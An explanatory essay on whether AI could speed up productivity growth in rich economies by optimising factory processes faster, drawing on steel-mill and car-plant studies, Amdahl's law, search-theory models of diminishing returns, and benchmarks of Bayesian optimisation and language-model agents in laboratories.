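# Could AI speed up productivity growth in the richest economies by optimising production processes many times faster?

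## What it means to optimise production faster, and why it might matter for growth

Process optimisation means changing how a factory makes something, measuring the result and keeping the changes that help. In *Tweaking and the Horndal effect* (2013), Hendel and Spiegel followed one steel melt shop doing this from January 1997 to September 2008. The shop melts scrap in batches in an electric furnace and casts the steel into billets, which a rolling mill turns into reinforcing bars for concrete. Its crews tried different ways of feeding scrap into the furnace and different timings for their tasks, and they cut planned maintenance from a day a week to about eight hours every two weeks. Daily output rose from about 300 tons to about 600 over the period, although the product and the size of the furnace stayed the same.

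Daily output here is the tons of steel in a batch, multiplied by the number of batches in a full day of running and by the share of the time that the shop runs. Batches grew from about 23 tons to well over 26. The shop went from a little over 15 batches a day to about 25, and from running 79% of the time to 93%. So most of the doubling came from finishing each batch faster.

Trial and error doesn't explain all of the growth. Hendel and Spiegel attribute a 14.4% rise in output to a bonus scheme for the crews and another 19.7% to better equipment. They can't attribute the remaining growth of 2.9% a year, or about 40% over the whole period, to anything specific. The managers thought it came from small adjustments, mostly suggested by the workers. This is thin evidence, since it consists of a residual and some interviews at one plant. The older case that gave the effect its name is also ambiguous.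 Productivity at the Horndal steel works in Sweden rose about 2% a year for 15 years without significant investment, but a later study attributed much of that to small equipment changes, reorganisation and harder work. Still, Hendel and Spiegel's melt shop kept improving for more than a decade, and small changes by people who knew the furnace are a plausible explanation.

All this took almost twelve years. If AI could plan, run and interpret such trials many times faster, would productivity in the richest economies grow faster, and for how long?

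### Productivity at the frontier

Productivity is output per unit of input. Economists often count only hours of labour as the input, but total factor productivity (TFP) is broader. It is output per unit of all inputs combined: labour, machines and, for a single plant, materials and energy. The choice of measure matters for the melt shop, whose TFP rose much less than its output because it needed roughly twice the scrap to make twice the steel, and scrap was 55% of its costs.

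The crews were doing process improvement, which means making the same product with fewer inputs, less waste or less time. Inventing a new or better product is a different route to growth. Tom Davidson, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2021, points out that an economy can double its output by making twice as many things or by making the same number of things twice as valuable, and that growth has in practice involved both. Faster factory trials most directly speed up process improvement. Product and process improvement overlap, though, because a new product usually needs a new process, which also has to be tuned.

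The frontier means the richest group of countries at any given time. *The Facts of Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones, follows the usual practice of letting the United States stand in for it. GDP per person there has grown at a remarkably steady 2% or so a year for nearly 150 years, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. For the stretch from 1900 to 2013, a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Comparing Economies Across Time and Space*, gives an average of 1.9% a year, enough to multiply income per person more than eightfold. (Income per person isn't the same thing as TFP. It also rises when people work longer hours, or when firms give each worker more machinery.)

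One extra percentage point of annual growth would make a big difference, cutting the time it takes income to double from about 35 years at 2% to about 23 at 3%. Electrification and computers both arrived during those 150 years without any obvious lasting jump in the growth rate, which is a reason for caution about the next technology, although growth might have slowed without them. Jones calls 2% a simple forecast that has worked very well historically, but argues that growth theory gives reasons why future growth could be slower or faster.

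Countries behind the frontier can also grow by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere. This catch-up growth can be much faster than 2%. Frontier growth comes from finding better methods when an economy or a firm already uses the best known ones.

### From faster trials to faster growth

For AI to speed up productivity growth this way, three conditions have to hold, and any one could fail even if the others hold. AI has to shorten the experiment cycle or find good settings in fewer trials, plants have to improve faster as a result, and the gains have to reach the whole economy.

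An experiment cycle is the loop of choosing a trial, setting it up, running it, measuring it and deciding what to try next. AI can most obviously help with the choosing. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an industrial laser that cuts silicon wafers into chips. The laser makes three passes with 11 settings in total, and poor settings crack or chip the product. An engineer normally needs two to four weeks to find good settings for a new kind of wafer. The software used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the process and uses it to pick the trial predicted to be most informative or give the best result. A technician ran the machine and took the measurements.

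The software took about three weeks, so it saved almost no calendar time. Its recipe cut 3.25 wafers an hour, 8% more than the engineer's 3.01, and one more round of refinement by an engineer raised the speed to 4.03, 34% above the engineer's original. But the bigger saving was probably the engineer's time. In *Evolutionary Operation*, the statistician George Box (1957) argued that a shortage of technical staff limited how fast industry could improve its processes, and he wanted ordinary plant personnel to run trials during normal production. If engineers' time is still the limit, a firm with software like this could tune many machines at once and improve faster overall, even though each machine still takes three weeks.

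Other designs do try to save time directly. Ahlers, Göllinger and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding*, simulate a machine that presses molten plastic into a mould. Their software calculates the next controller settings while the last part cools, so the calculation adds no delay between parts. Over 20 rounds of tuning, it matched or beat a standard version of Bayesian optimisation, with fewer of the very bad trials that produce scrap and can damage the machine on a real line. It avoids such trials by staying close to settings that already work, so it may miss much better settings further away. The evidence on this link consists of theory about the gains from search, plus trials in laboratories and on test equipment.

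Running more trials doesn't guarantee that a plant will improve. Lapré and Van Wassenhove, in *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories*, describe a production line that a manufacturer set up specifically to learn about its own process through scientific experiments, with very large productivity gains. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reviews work on the same firm, a maker of steel cord for tyres, and finds more mixed results. Projects that explained why something worked and also showed operators how to do it sped up the fall in waste. Projects that offered an explanation without a tested way to act on it, often from the central research department, slowed it down. An AI that generates plausible theories faster than the plant can check them might well have the same slowing effect.

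Plants also vary widely in how much they learn from ordinary production. Economists describe this learning with a learning curve, the regular fall in unit cost as cumulative output rises. Across more than 100 studies that Lapré cites, unit cost after a doubling of cumulative output ranged from 55% to 108% of its previous level, so some operations got much cheaper and a few got more expensive. Judging whether AI moves a plant towards the lower end of that range requires records from working factories, including records of ramp-up (the period between the first unit off a new line and stable output at the planned volume and quality) and of scale-up from pilot size to commercial volume.

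The gains then have to spread, which depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. In the melt shop, furnace capacity and scrap have an elasticity of roughly zero, because a bigger furnace doesn't help a crew that has run out of scrap. Two brands of identical bolt are at the opposite extreme. Most things lie in between, and an elasticity of one separates poor substitutes from good ones.

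To see why, suppose factory goods halve in price relative to everything else. With an elasticity above one, people buy more than twice as many of them relative to other things, so factories take a growing share of spending and further progress there adds more to overall growth. If the elasticity is below one, people buy less than twice as many, spending shifts towards things that didn't get cheaper, such as nursing or haircuts, and the next improvement in factories raises total output by less than the last one did. Growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth into the parts due to each input, each sector and TFP, is the main way to estimate these effects. It has to allow for weak links, which are tasks that nothing else can replace and that therefore limit total output. Some growth models allow for much larger effects, up to "explosive" growth of 30% a year, but Davidson's condition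 for that is AI that can do most jobs, not just run and upgrade factories.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose all three links hold, and AI makes an economy 50% more productive than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread over ten years. That adds about 4 percentage points a year. An economy that was growing at 2% grows at about 6% for a decade, and then goes back to 2%. This is a level gain. People stay 50% better off than they would have been, permanently, but growth is no faster than before. (If the same gain reaches only a sector that makes up a tenth of the economy, the boost to the total is more like 0.4 points a year while it lasts.)

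A growth gain is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If growth rose from 2% to 3% a year and stayed there, the economy would be only 10% richer after ten years than it would have been at 2%. It would take about 42 years to be 50% richer. After a century, it would be more than two and a half times as rich, and the gap would still be widening.

While it lasts, a temporary burst of growth is easy to mistake for a permanent rise in the growth rate. If AI had compressed the twelve years of tweaks behind the melt shop's unexplained 40% gain into two, those tweaks would have produced growth of about 18% a year. Growth from tweaking in year three would depend on whether there was anything left to improve, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the first two years could be badly wrong.

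The available cases differ on that. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) tracked nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant in the year after a major redesign. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, then drifted down to around 10 over the rest of the year. The previous model had been in production for more than six years, and its defect rate hardly moved in the last year. Faster trials on a line like that would mostly make the gains run out sooner. The melt shop, by contrast, was still improving after more than a decade. Part of the difference may just be in what was measured, since defects can't go below zero and output has no such obvious limit.

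When the car plant introduced a second version of the car, defects on the new version began high and then fell quickly, and the same happened with a third version. A long enough run of level gains, each beginning as the last one fades, would show up in national statistics as a growth gain. So for faster optimisation to raise the growth rate permanently, new products, machines and materials to optimise have to keep arriving, and at a faster rate than they do today.

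### Catching up inside a rich economy

Even in the United States, some of what AI could do in factories is catch-up between firms rather than frontier growth. Plants in the same industry differ a lot in productivity, so a tool that brought ordinary plants up to the standard of the best would raise national TFP without anyone discovering a better method. The gain could be very valuable, but it would be a one-time rise in the level of productivity, limited by the gap between ordinary plants and the best ones.

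The two kinds of improvement are hard to separate in practice. The melt shop used a technology in commercial use since the early 1900s, and under its previous owners relations between managers and workers had been bad. Its rise from 79% running time to 93% looks largely like a poorly run plant becoming a well run one. The laser is a clearer case of improving on the best available practice, at least by the standard of that one engineer's recipe, but a firm without such an engineer would be using the same software to catch up.

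Good practice seems to spread more easily within a plant than between plants. When the car plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first, the new workers had spent one week watching the existing ones, and their defect rate was lower than the first shift's almost from the start. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and organisation rather than in individual workers. When the cord manufacturer copied its experimental line to other plants, the results fell short of expectations. Lapré attributes this to managers who weren't convinced by the idea and to teams without the range of knowledge to solve problems that crossed departments. Software could supply some of the missing knowledge, but it is less clear whether it would help convince managers.

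## Theory: how many more experiments, and how much each one adds

How fast trials improve a process depends on how many trials a plant finishes in a year and how much each one adds. AI could greatly increase the number of trials in some plants and hardly change it in others. The gain from each trial normally falls as trials accumulate.

### The experiment cycle and Amdahl's law

In an invented example, choosing a trial takes 2 days, setting it up 1, running it 10 and measuring the result 2, for a total of 15 days. Even if software chose instantly, the cycle would still take 13 days, so faster choosing alone would let the plant run at most 1.15 times as many trials.

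This is Amdahl's law. If a share p of the time goes on steps that become s times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s gets, the speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − p), which in the example is 15/13. The law comes from computing, where Amdahl (1967) originally argued, without equations, that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless the steps that had to happen in sequence sped up by nearly as much. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) describes a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function took no time, the program would run at most four times faster.

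The table continues the invented example, with each row adding one change to those above it.

| Change | Days per trial | Trials needed | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | all | 1x |
| Choosing takes no time | 13 | all | 1.15x |
| Set-up and measurement take half as long | 11.5 | all | 1.3x |
| Better choices mean fewer trials | 11.5 | a third | 3.9x |
| A 2-day partial test replaces the 10-day run | 3.5 | a third | about 13x |

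Nearly all of the gain comes from the last two rows. The changes also reinforce each other. The partial test would have multiplied the speed of the original 15-day cycle by only 2.1, but it multiplies the speed by 3.3 once the other steps have shrunk.

So the overall speedup depends mostly on the physical steps. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate that future AI could speed up cognitive research tasks by as much as 100x and physical ones by as much as 25x. In the invented cycle, choosing 100 times faster speeds up the whole cycle by only 1.15x. If the other 13 days of work also went 25 times faster, the whole cycle would speed up by about 28x. The eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that experiments would speed up by anything close to 25x. Laboratory biology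 also has delays that many factories don't, such as waiting for cells to grow, so neither estimate applies directly to factories.

People who apply this reasoning to research disagree about which part will stay slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that it will be human insight. If 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes that part almost instant, but the other 10% is a chain of ideas that have to come one after another, research speeds up about tenfold. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, assumes instead that AI does nearly all of the thinking better and faster than people, and concludes that access to the physical world becomes the limit. DeBardeleben's view seems closer to the truth for tuning a factory process, because most of the ideas are modest, such as a higher temperature or a shorter pause, and someone still has to run the line to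 find out whether they work.

Amdahl's law describes one trial at a time, though, and plants often run many at once. Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, note that a single chip plant can have 50 experiments under way. Suppose a plant has room for 50 trials at once and each runs for 10 days, so the line can take five new trials a day. If it has five engineers who each need two days to plan a trial, they can start only 2.5 a day. Software that plans instantly would double the number of trials, to the line's limit of five a day, even though it shortens each one by only two days out of 15. The value of faster planning therefore depends on whether a plant is short of engineers, as Box thought in the 1950s, or short of machine time.

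### Needing fewer trials

Long before AI, plants could get more from each trial by running a factorial experiment, which varies several settings together. A report by the US National Bureau of Standards contrasts this with the more obvious approach of changing one setting at a time, for example by testing several pressures at a fixed temperature and then several temperatures at the best pressure. In a factorial experiment with two settings at two levels each, the plant runs all four combinations. Two runs have high pressure and two have low pressure, and the same four runs also split evenly by temperature, so every run provides information about both settings. The plant would need six runs to get equally precise estimates by changing one setting at a time.

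Changing several settings at once saves more runs as the number of settings grows. Eight well-chosen runs can estimate the effects of seven settings as precisely as 32 runs that change them one by one, provided that the settings don't interact much. When they do interact, changing one at a time can fail completely, because a higher temperature might help only at a higher pressure. A fuller factorial experiment detects such interactions. These designs are decades old, so the gain from AI will be smaller at a plant that already uses them than at one where engineers still change one setting at a time.

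Box's evolutionary operation avoids the cost of stopping production. The plant changes a few settings during normal running, by amounts small enough that the product can still be sold, and repeats the changes until it can distinguish their effect from random variation. It then moves to the better settings and starts again. Box summed up the idea as running a process to generate both a product and information on how to improve it. According to Bohn and Lapré, factories made little use of the method, while companies such as Amazon and Google tune their web pages this way all the time.

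Noise probably explains some of that difference. A website can show a new page to very many visitors in a day, while a factory makes far fewer batches. Suppose output varies by 5% (one standard deviation) from batch to batch for no known reason. By common statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real improvement), a plant needs about 100 batches at each of two settings to detect a 2% gain, and about 400 at each to detect a 1% gain. At 25 batches a day, the rate the melt shop eventually reached, detecting the 2% gain takes eight days and detecting the 1% gain takes a month. Trials therefore take longer as a process gets better, because the remaining improvements tend to be small.

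In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn used data from five chip plants to estimate how badly noise would mislead engineers running identical experiments in each. Noise levels were high in all but the best plants. AI can't remove this problem by thinking more about the next trial, but it could reduce it by working out where the variation comes from. If software traces enough of the variation to the raw material or the weather to halve the unexplained part, the plant needs only a quarter as many batches.

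*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method used in the trials on the wafer-cutting laser. The software first tests a few settings spread across the range. It then fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. The model predicts the result for each untested setting, with a margin of uncertainty that widens with distance from the tested settings. The software scores the untested settings by a selection rule, runs the one with the highest score, updates the model with the result and repeats until the budget for experiments runs out.

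The most common selection rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best output so far is 100 units an hour. The model predicts 101 for setting A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 98 for setting B, with a standard deviation of 6. Expected improvement is about 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so the software tries B, even though B's predicted output is below the current best. The gain from B could be large, and the plant can go back to its previous setting if B fails.

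According to Frazier, the method is practical for up to about 20 settings and a few hundred trials. The method treats the process as a black box, using no physics or chemistry beyond what the user builds into the statistical model.

### Shorter trials, and more at once

Simulation can replace some physical trials. DeBardeleben points out that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone runs an experiment, which makes the remaining experiments more valuable. Progress can be very fast in fields where a computer can check ideas as well as produce them. One public mathematics table lists the largest known networks of 126 types, and contributors replaced records in it 192 times between January and early October 2026, a burst that coincided with the arrival of strong AI systems. But a factory simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. If nobody has measured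 how a new alloy behaves in an old furnace, reasoning can't supply the missing number, so plants would still need physical trials to find out where their simulations are wrong.

A partial test shortens the run instead. A chip maker might put a wafer through five steps of a process rather than several hundred, or a battery maker might predict a cell's lifetime from its first few charges. Engineers can use some versions of Bayesian optimisation to decide when a quick, rough test is enough and when a full one is worth running. The risk is that settings that do well in the partial test will fail in full production. If one trial in five in the invented cycle also needs the full 10-day run to confirm its result, the average cycle rises from 3.5 days to 5.5 and the overall speed-up falls from about 13x to about 8x.

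Plants can also run more trials side by side, but then the result of one can't inform the design of the others. This doesn't matter for blind trial and error, where no trial depends on earlier results. But when plants use each result to choose the next trial, they will usually learn less from ten trials at once than from ten in a row. Extra trials also compete with production. In chip plants, according to Bohn and Lapré, engineers can put an experimental lot at the front of every queue, which roughly halves the time to a result but slows the ordinary lots. Even then, a result generally takes more than a month.

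### Diminishing returns

John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) offers an explanation of why improvement slows down. In Muth's model, a plant draws methods at random from a fixed population of possibilities and switches whenever it finds a cheaper one. The cheaper its current method, the less likely a random draw is to beat it.

Suppose that the chance of drawing a method with a cost below c is proportional to c^k. A higher k means that very cheap methods are rarer. After n trials, the chance that the next draw beats the best method so far is typically about 1/n, so the best cost falls as n^(-1/k). With k = 3, halving the cost takes eight times as many trials, and ten times as many trials cut it to 46% of what it was. Doubling the trials cuts it to about 79%, which is close to a typical learning curve, so 3 is a reasonable value to work with, although learning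 curves track cumulative output rather than trials.

Jones (2022) shows the slowdown another way in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. After K random draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/K, whatever distribution the draws come from. For a plant that makes 1,000 blind trials, these chances add up to between six and seven expected improvements on its first method. The next 9,000 trials add only two or three more.

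Suppose that a plant runs trials at a steady rate for ten years, and AI then permanently raises the rate tenfold. If input prices stay the same, productivity is the inverse of cost, so it rises in proportion to n^(1/3). The table compares this plant with an identical one whose trial rate never changes.

| Time | Growth without the change | Growth with it | Productivity gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
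| Year 10, just after the change | 3.3% a year | 33% a year | 0% |
| Year 11 | 3.0% | 17% | 22% |
| Year 15 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 59% |
| Year 20 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 77% |
| Year 40 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 98% |

Growth starts at 33% a year, ten times its old rate, but drops so quickly that productivity rises by only 26% over the first full year. Within ten years growth is back to 3.0%, slightly below its rate before AI arrived, although the plant is still running ten times as many trials a year. The gap in productivity keeps widening but never exceeds 115%, because the cube root of ten is about 2.15. This is a large gain in the level of productivity, but not a lasting increase in its growth rate. The modest speed-ups from the invented cycle give much smaller gains. A plant that saves only the choosing time ends up with costs about 5% lower than otherwise, compared with 57% lower for the full 13x speed-up.

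These figures probably overstate the savings at most plants, because they allow cost to fall towards zero. Muth's theory also allows for cost reductions that eventually stop. In the melt shop, scrap was 55% of costs, and tuning can't do much to reduce the amount of iron in a steel bar. If the cost of scrap stays fixed and the rest follows the model with k = 3, ten times as many trials bring total cost down to 76% of its old level instead of 46%.

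### What lasting growth would take

In Muth's model, productivity grows at a steady rate only if the cumulative number of trials grows at k times that rate. With k = 3, productivity growth of 2% a year requires the cumulative number of trials to grow by 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years. Productivity growth of 3% requires a doubling about every eight years. If AI raises the trial rate tenfold only once, it provides as many extra trials as 38 years of growth at 6%, and then the effect fades. To raise productivity growth permanently, AI would have to keep making experiments faster, or plants would have to keep adding experimental capacity.

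Even that might not be enough if very good methods are rarer than Muth's assumption about cost implies. Under that assumption, a small but useful share of untried methods is far better than anything in use, a pattern called a Pareto, or thick, tail. Jones shows that if the distribution is exponential instead, each tenfold increase in trials adds the same fixed amount to productivity, so the growth rate falls towards zero even if the number of trials grows exponentially.

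Jones's solution is to combine ingredients. Twenty ingredients, each of which can be in or out of a recipe, give about a million recipes, and every new ingredient doubles the number. If the number of ingredients researchers have worked through grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows fast enough to restore steady growth. No factory could keep up with that doubling for long by physically testing recipes. AI would have to predict how most combinations perform without anybody making them, which is much harder than choosing the next trial well.

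The other possibility is to search somewhere new. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, studied sugarcane breeding in Barbados. A breeding station that selected from random crossings released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began a programme of deliberately crossing plants for particular traits, which produced 14 commercially important varieties in about ten years. The new programme needed 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, so its returns were already diminishing, but the old programme needed 13,000 seedlings per success in the same decade.

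Their model separates applied research, which tests methods from a given distribution, from basic research, which improves the distribution. If both continue at a constant pace, the methods in use eventually improve at the same pace as basic research improves the distribution. A permanent increase in testing widens the lead of the methods in use over the average untested method, but this is a one-time gain. With no basic research at all, the likely gain from another trial eventually falls below its cost, so testing stops and the technology stagnates. AI that makes trials cheaper would delay this stagnation, but AI would have to speed up basic research to raise the growth rate in this model.

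### Parts that depend on each other

Muth treats a process as one thing with a single cost. Real processes have many parts, and changing one often disrupts others. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues) simulates shop-floor learning with interacting parts. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) simplifies that model enough to solve it mathematically. In each trial, the simplified model picks a part, randomly redraws its cost and the costs of all the parts it affects, and keeps the new costs only if their total is lower.

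If each change affects d parts, all d new costs have to be reasonably low at the same time, which gets much less likely as d rises. The exponent k from Muth's model becomes γ × d, where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1, ten times as many trials cut cost to about 10% of its old level when parts are independent, to 46% when each change affects three parts, and to 79% when it affects ten. The total number of parts doesn't change the long-run rate of improvement, although a design with more parts takes longer to reach that rate.

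When some parts have more connections than others, the part that improves most slowly eventually determines how fast the whole process improves. In one simulated design with seven parts, the slowest could change only as part of a group of four. It came to account for most of the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods, with occasional large drops. Ten times as many trials would lower the cost of such a process by less than an estimate based on its average part would predict.

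McNerney and colleagues infer that reducing the connections between parts would speed up improvement. AI could help with this as well as with running more trials. If engineers redesign a line so that a typical change affects two parts instead of three, ten times as many trials would cut cost to 32% of its earlier level instead of 46%. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Researchers can test the model by checking a map of the connections between a design's parts against the design's history of cost reductions, but γ is hard to measure separately, and they disagree about whether output, investment or time is the best proxy for the number of trials.

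### If the trials aren't blind

These search models all assume random draws. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better by using knowledge of science, engineering and past designs. Engineers already use such knowledge, and a capable AI would use it more, so it matters how the results change when draws aren't random.

If each of the AI's trials is worth ten blind ones, the effect is the same as a tenfold rise in the trial rate, and the growth table above still applies. Better choices could also change the exponent, so that each further trial loses less of its value. Theory gives mixed guidance on that. Adam Bull's *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) proves that if a search method knows only how smoothly results vary with the settings, the best guarantee it can offer is that the gap between the best result so far and the true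 optimum shrinks as n^(-ν/d), where ν measures smoothness and d is now the number of settings. With ν = 2.5, a typical choice, ten times as many trials cut the gap to about 6% of its old size for two settings, but only to 59% for 11 settings, the number on the wafer-cutting laser.

Random trials do almost as well on that measure. If results fall away from the optimum like the sides of a bowl, running ten times as many random trials over 11 settings shrinks the gap between the best result and the optimum to about 66% of its previous size. So when there are many settings and we know only that results vary smoothly with them, even a perfect search method faces steep diminishing returns.

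But a good engineer knows much more than that. If engineers know that results near the optimum are a quadratic function of all 11 settings, they can calculate the optimum from 78 accurate measurements, without searching. Knowledge of the physics can reduce the number further. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which tuned two timings in a simulated process that deposits very thin films. The agents used the fact that film growth levels off once each dose is long enough, and they finished after an average of 5 to 26 samples, depending on the process and the starting point. They sometimes stopped too early. On the slowest process, after a poor starting guess, the GPT-5 agent's final settings gave an average of 86% of the maximum growth.

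Two timings in a simulation are limited evidence about a whole factory, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear. If an AI understood a process well enough to halve the remaining gap to the optimum every month, it would get 90% of the possible gain in a little over three months and 99.9% in ten. Blind search might have spread the same gain over decades. A capable AI would therefore probably make the burst of growth larger and shorter than in the growth table, and growth afterwards would depend even more on how often plants get a new process to tune. AI might help design new processes too, but plants would still have to build and install equipment such as a new furnace before tuning it.

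## Trials in laboratories and on test equipment

Laboratories are the easiest place to measure how many trials AI saves, because researchers can repeat the same search with and without it. Most of the studies use closed-loop experimentation, in which software uses earlier results to choose each trial and machines carry it out. Researchers call a laboratory that works this way a self-driving laboratory.

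### Acceleration factors

Researchers usually measure the saving by the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the software needs. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies, almost all of which used Bayesian optimisation. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

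The most common reference method is random search, partly because its results are easy to predict. Suppose 1% of all settings would hit the target. Each random trial then misses with probability 0.99, and the chance that n trials all miss is 0.99^n. This falls to one half at n = 69, so random search typically needs about 69 trials. A method that needs 6 times fewer trials would typically take about 12.

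Engineers don't tune processes at random, though, and the speedup depends heavily on the method the software is compared with. These are some of the results Adesiji and colleagues collected.

| Task | Settings | Compared with | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toughness of a small structure | 4 | a grid | 18 or 56, depending on the target |
| Toughness of a small structure | 4 | random search | 2 to 8, depending on the algorithm |
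| Toughness of a small structure | 4 | standard Bayesian optimisation | 1.4 |
| Conductivity and processing temperature of a film | 4 | random search | 100 |
| Conductivity and processing temperature of a film | 4 | a genetic algorithm | 20 |
| Best temperature for a synthesis | 1 | human experts | 1.3 |

Of the 33 factors the review lists, the 19 that use random search as the baseline have a median of 5, while the six that use a grid or a similar evenly spread design have a median of about 35. An evenly spread design does badly because it keeps running trials in regions that the first few results would have ruled out. The factor also depends on the target. In the toughness study with the grid, it is 18 if the target is the best structure the grid found, and 56 if the target is the best one the software found.

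For a factory, the most relevant baseline is a skilled engineer, but there is very little evidence comparing software with one. Only one of the 33 factors comes from a direct comparison of Bayesian optimisation with people. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best synthesis temperature and the software needed 10, which gives a factor of about 1.3. Software has little room to do better when there is only one setting to adjust, and factors tend to rise with the number of settings, so 1.3 is probably too low for something like the wafer-cutting laser, which has 11.

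In Muth's model with k = 3, a plant that gets six times as much out of each trial ends up with costs about 45% lower than it otherwise would, compared with only about 8% lower if it gets 1.3 times as much.

Finding a good process sooner also differs from finding a better one. Adesiji and colleagues measure how much better the results are with an enhancement factor, the software's best result after a given number of trials divided by the reference method's best result after the same number. The factor usually peaks at 10 to 20 trials per setting, which would be 110 to 220 trials on the laser, and then declines as the slower method catches up. In the toughness studies it never got much above 1.2. So a plant that spends years tuning the same product might end up with only a slightly better process.

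Published speed-up factors probably overstate what a typical user would get. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40% reported any benchmark. A group whose software barely beat random search has little reason to publish one. Most of the comparisons are also retrospective: the software picks from a table of completed experiments, so no machine can break down during the test. The count of experiments also often leaves out those that people ran beforehand to build the system and find workable ranges for the settings.

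### Engineers against algorithms

The 2023 Nature paper *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, by Kanarik and colleagues, reports the best-known contest between engineers and algorithms in chip making. Engineers and Bayesian optimisation algorithms tuned a simulated plasma etch, a step that uses ionised gas to cut narrow holes into a wafer. Each experiment had a price, and the aim was to reach the target at the lowest total cost. Engineers made quick progress at first, then spent heavily on the last adjustments. The algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, rarely beat the best engineer. But when an expert engineer did the early work and an algorithm did the fine tuning, the total cost was about half what the engineer needed alone.

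A chemistry contest showed a similar pattern. Adesiji and colleagues describe a study in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten settings. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the optimiser's. By the fifteenth experiment, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists found.

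People seem to do better than software at first because they know some chemistry or physics, but software overtakes them as data accumulate because it makes better use of the data. The main change since 2023 is that language models can supply some of that knowledge.

### Adding a language model

Yanguas-Gil tested AI agents using o3 and GPT-5 in a simulation of atomic layer deposition, a chip-making step that alternates doses of two gases. Each dose has to last until film growth levels off. In most conditions the agents needed an average of 10 to 15 samples to find the dose times, about as many as human experts report needing to characterise a real process. An earlier machine-learning method needed almost ten times as many, but it also tuned the pauses between doses, which is a harder problem.

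Prior knowledge reduced the number of trials needed. On one of the processes, the o3 agent needed 21 samples on average when it had no starting guess. Yanguas-Gil then added a hint, such as that one gas probably had a low vapour pressure or that a dose of around one second was a sensible starting point. With hints, the average fell to between 13 and 16 samples, and the final settings were about equally good. An engineer who knows the equipment could presumably give much better hints.

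The agent did worse when Yanguas-Gil added a flaw that makes the film keep growing for as long as the dose lasts. It recognised the problem in only 14 of 30 runs. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but in many runs it never tried a dose long enough to show that growth wasn't levelling off. For fully automatic tuning of a well-behaved process, Yanguas-Gil sees no significant advantage in using agents over older algorithms or simple rules. The agents' advantage is that people can give them instructions and background in ordinary language.

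It is also unclear how much language models learn from the results they get. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu gave open-source models experimental results on genetics and molecular properties, first as recorded and then in shuffled order. The models did equally well with both, so they were relying on prior knowledge, and classical methods beat them. Stronger models did better in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* by Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), which tested five reasoning models on two benchmark problems, one with seven settings and one with ten. The models working alone sometimes matched or beat a hybrid that combined a language model with Bayesian optimisation.

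Some of the same group then ran a real contest on a catalyst with 25 settings. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, gave a team of chemists and a language model 160 experiments each. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *La Agente Óptima* that the model concentrated on a narrow range of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The chemists explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active, on average, than those from two runs of the model. But they spent 34.7 hours thinking, about 13 minutes per experiment, while the model needed about an hour in total and ran experiments at twice the rate. If a factory is short of engineers, a somewhat worse answer in a thirtieth of the thinking time could be well worth accepting.

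Möller and colleagues' own system, OPTIMA, combines a language model with Bayesian optimisation. The language model sets up the search, checks for problems and changes the plan when the user's goal changes, while Bayesian optimisation makes the routine choices. The researchers tested OPTIMA on an automated flow reactor, tuning seven settings of a reaction that attaches a fluorine-containing group to a molecule. The best of six starting experiments gave a yield of 30%, and OPTIMA had reached 58.8% after 23 valid experiments.

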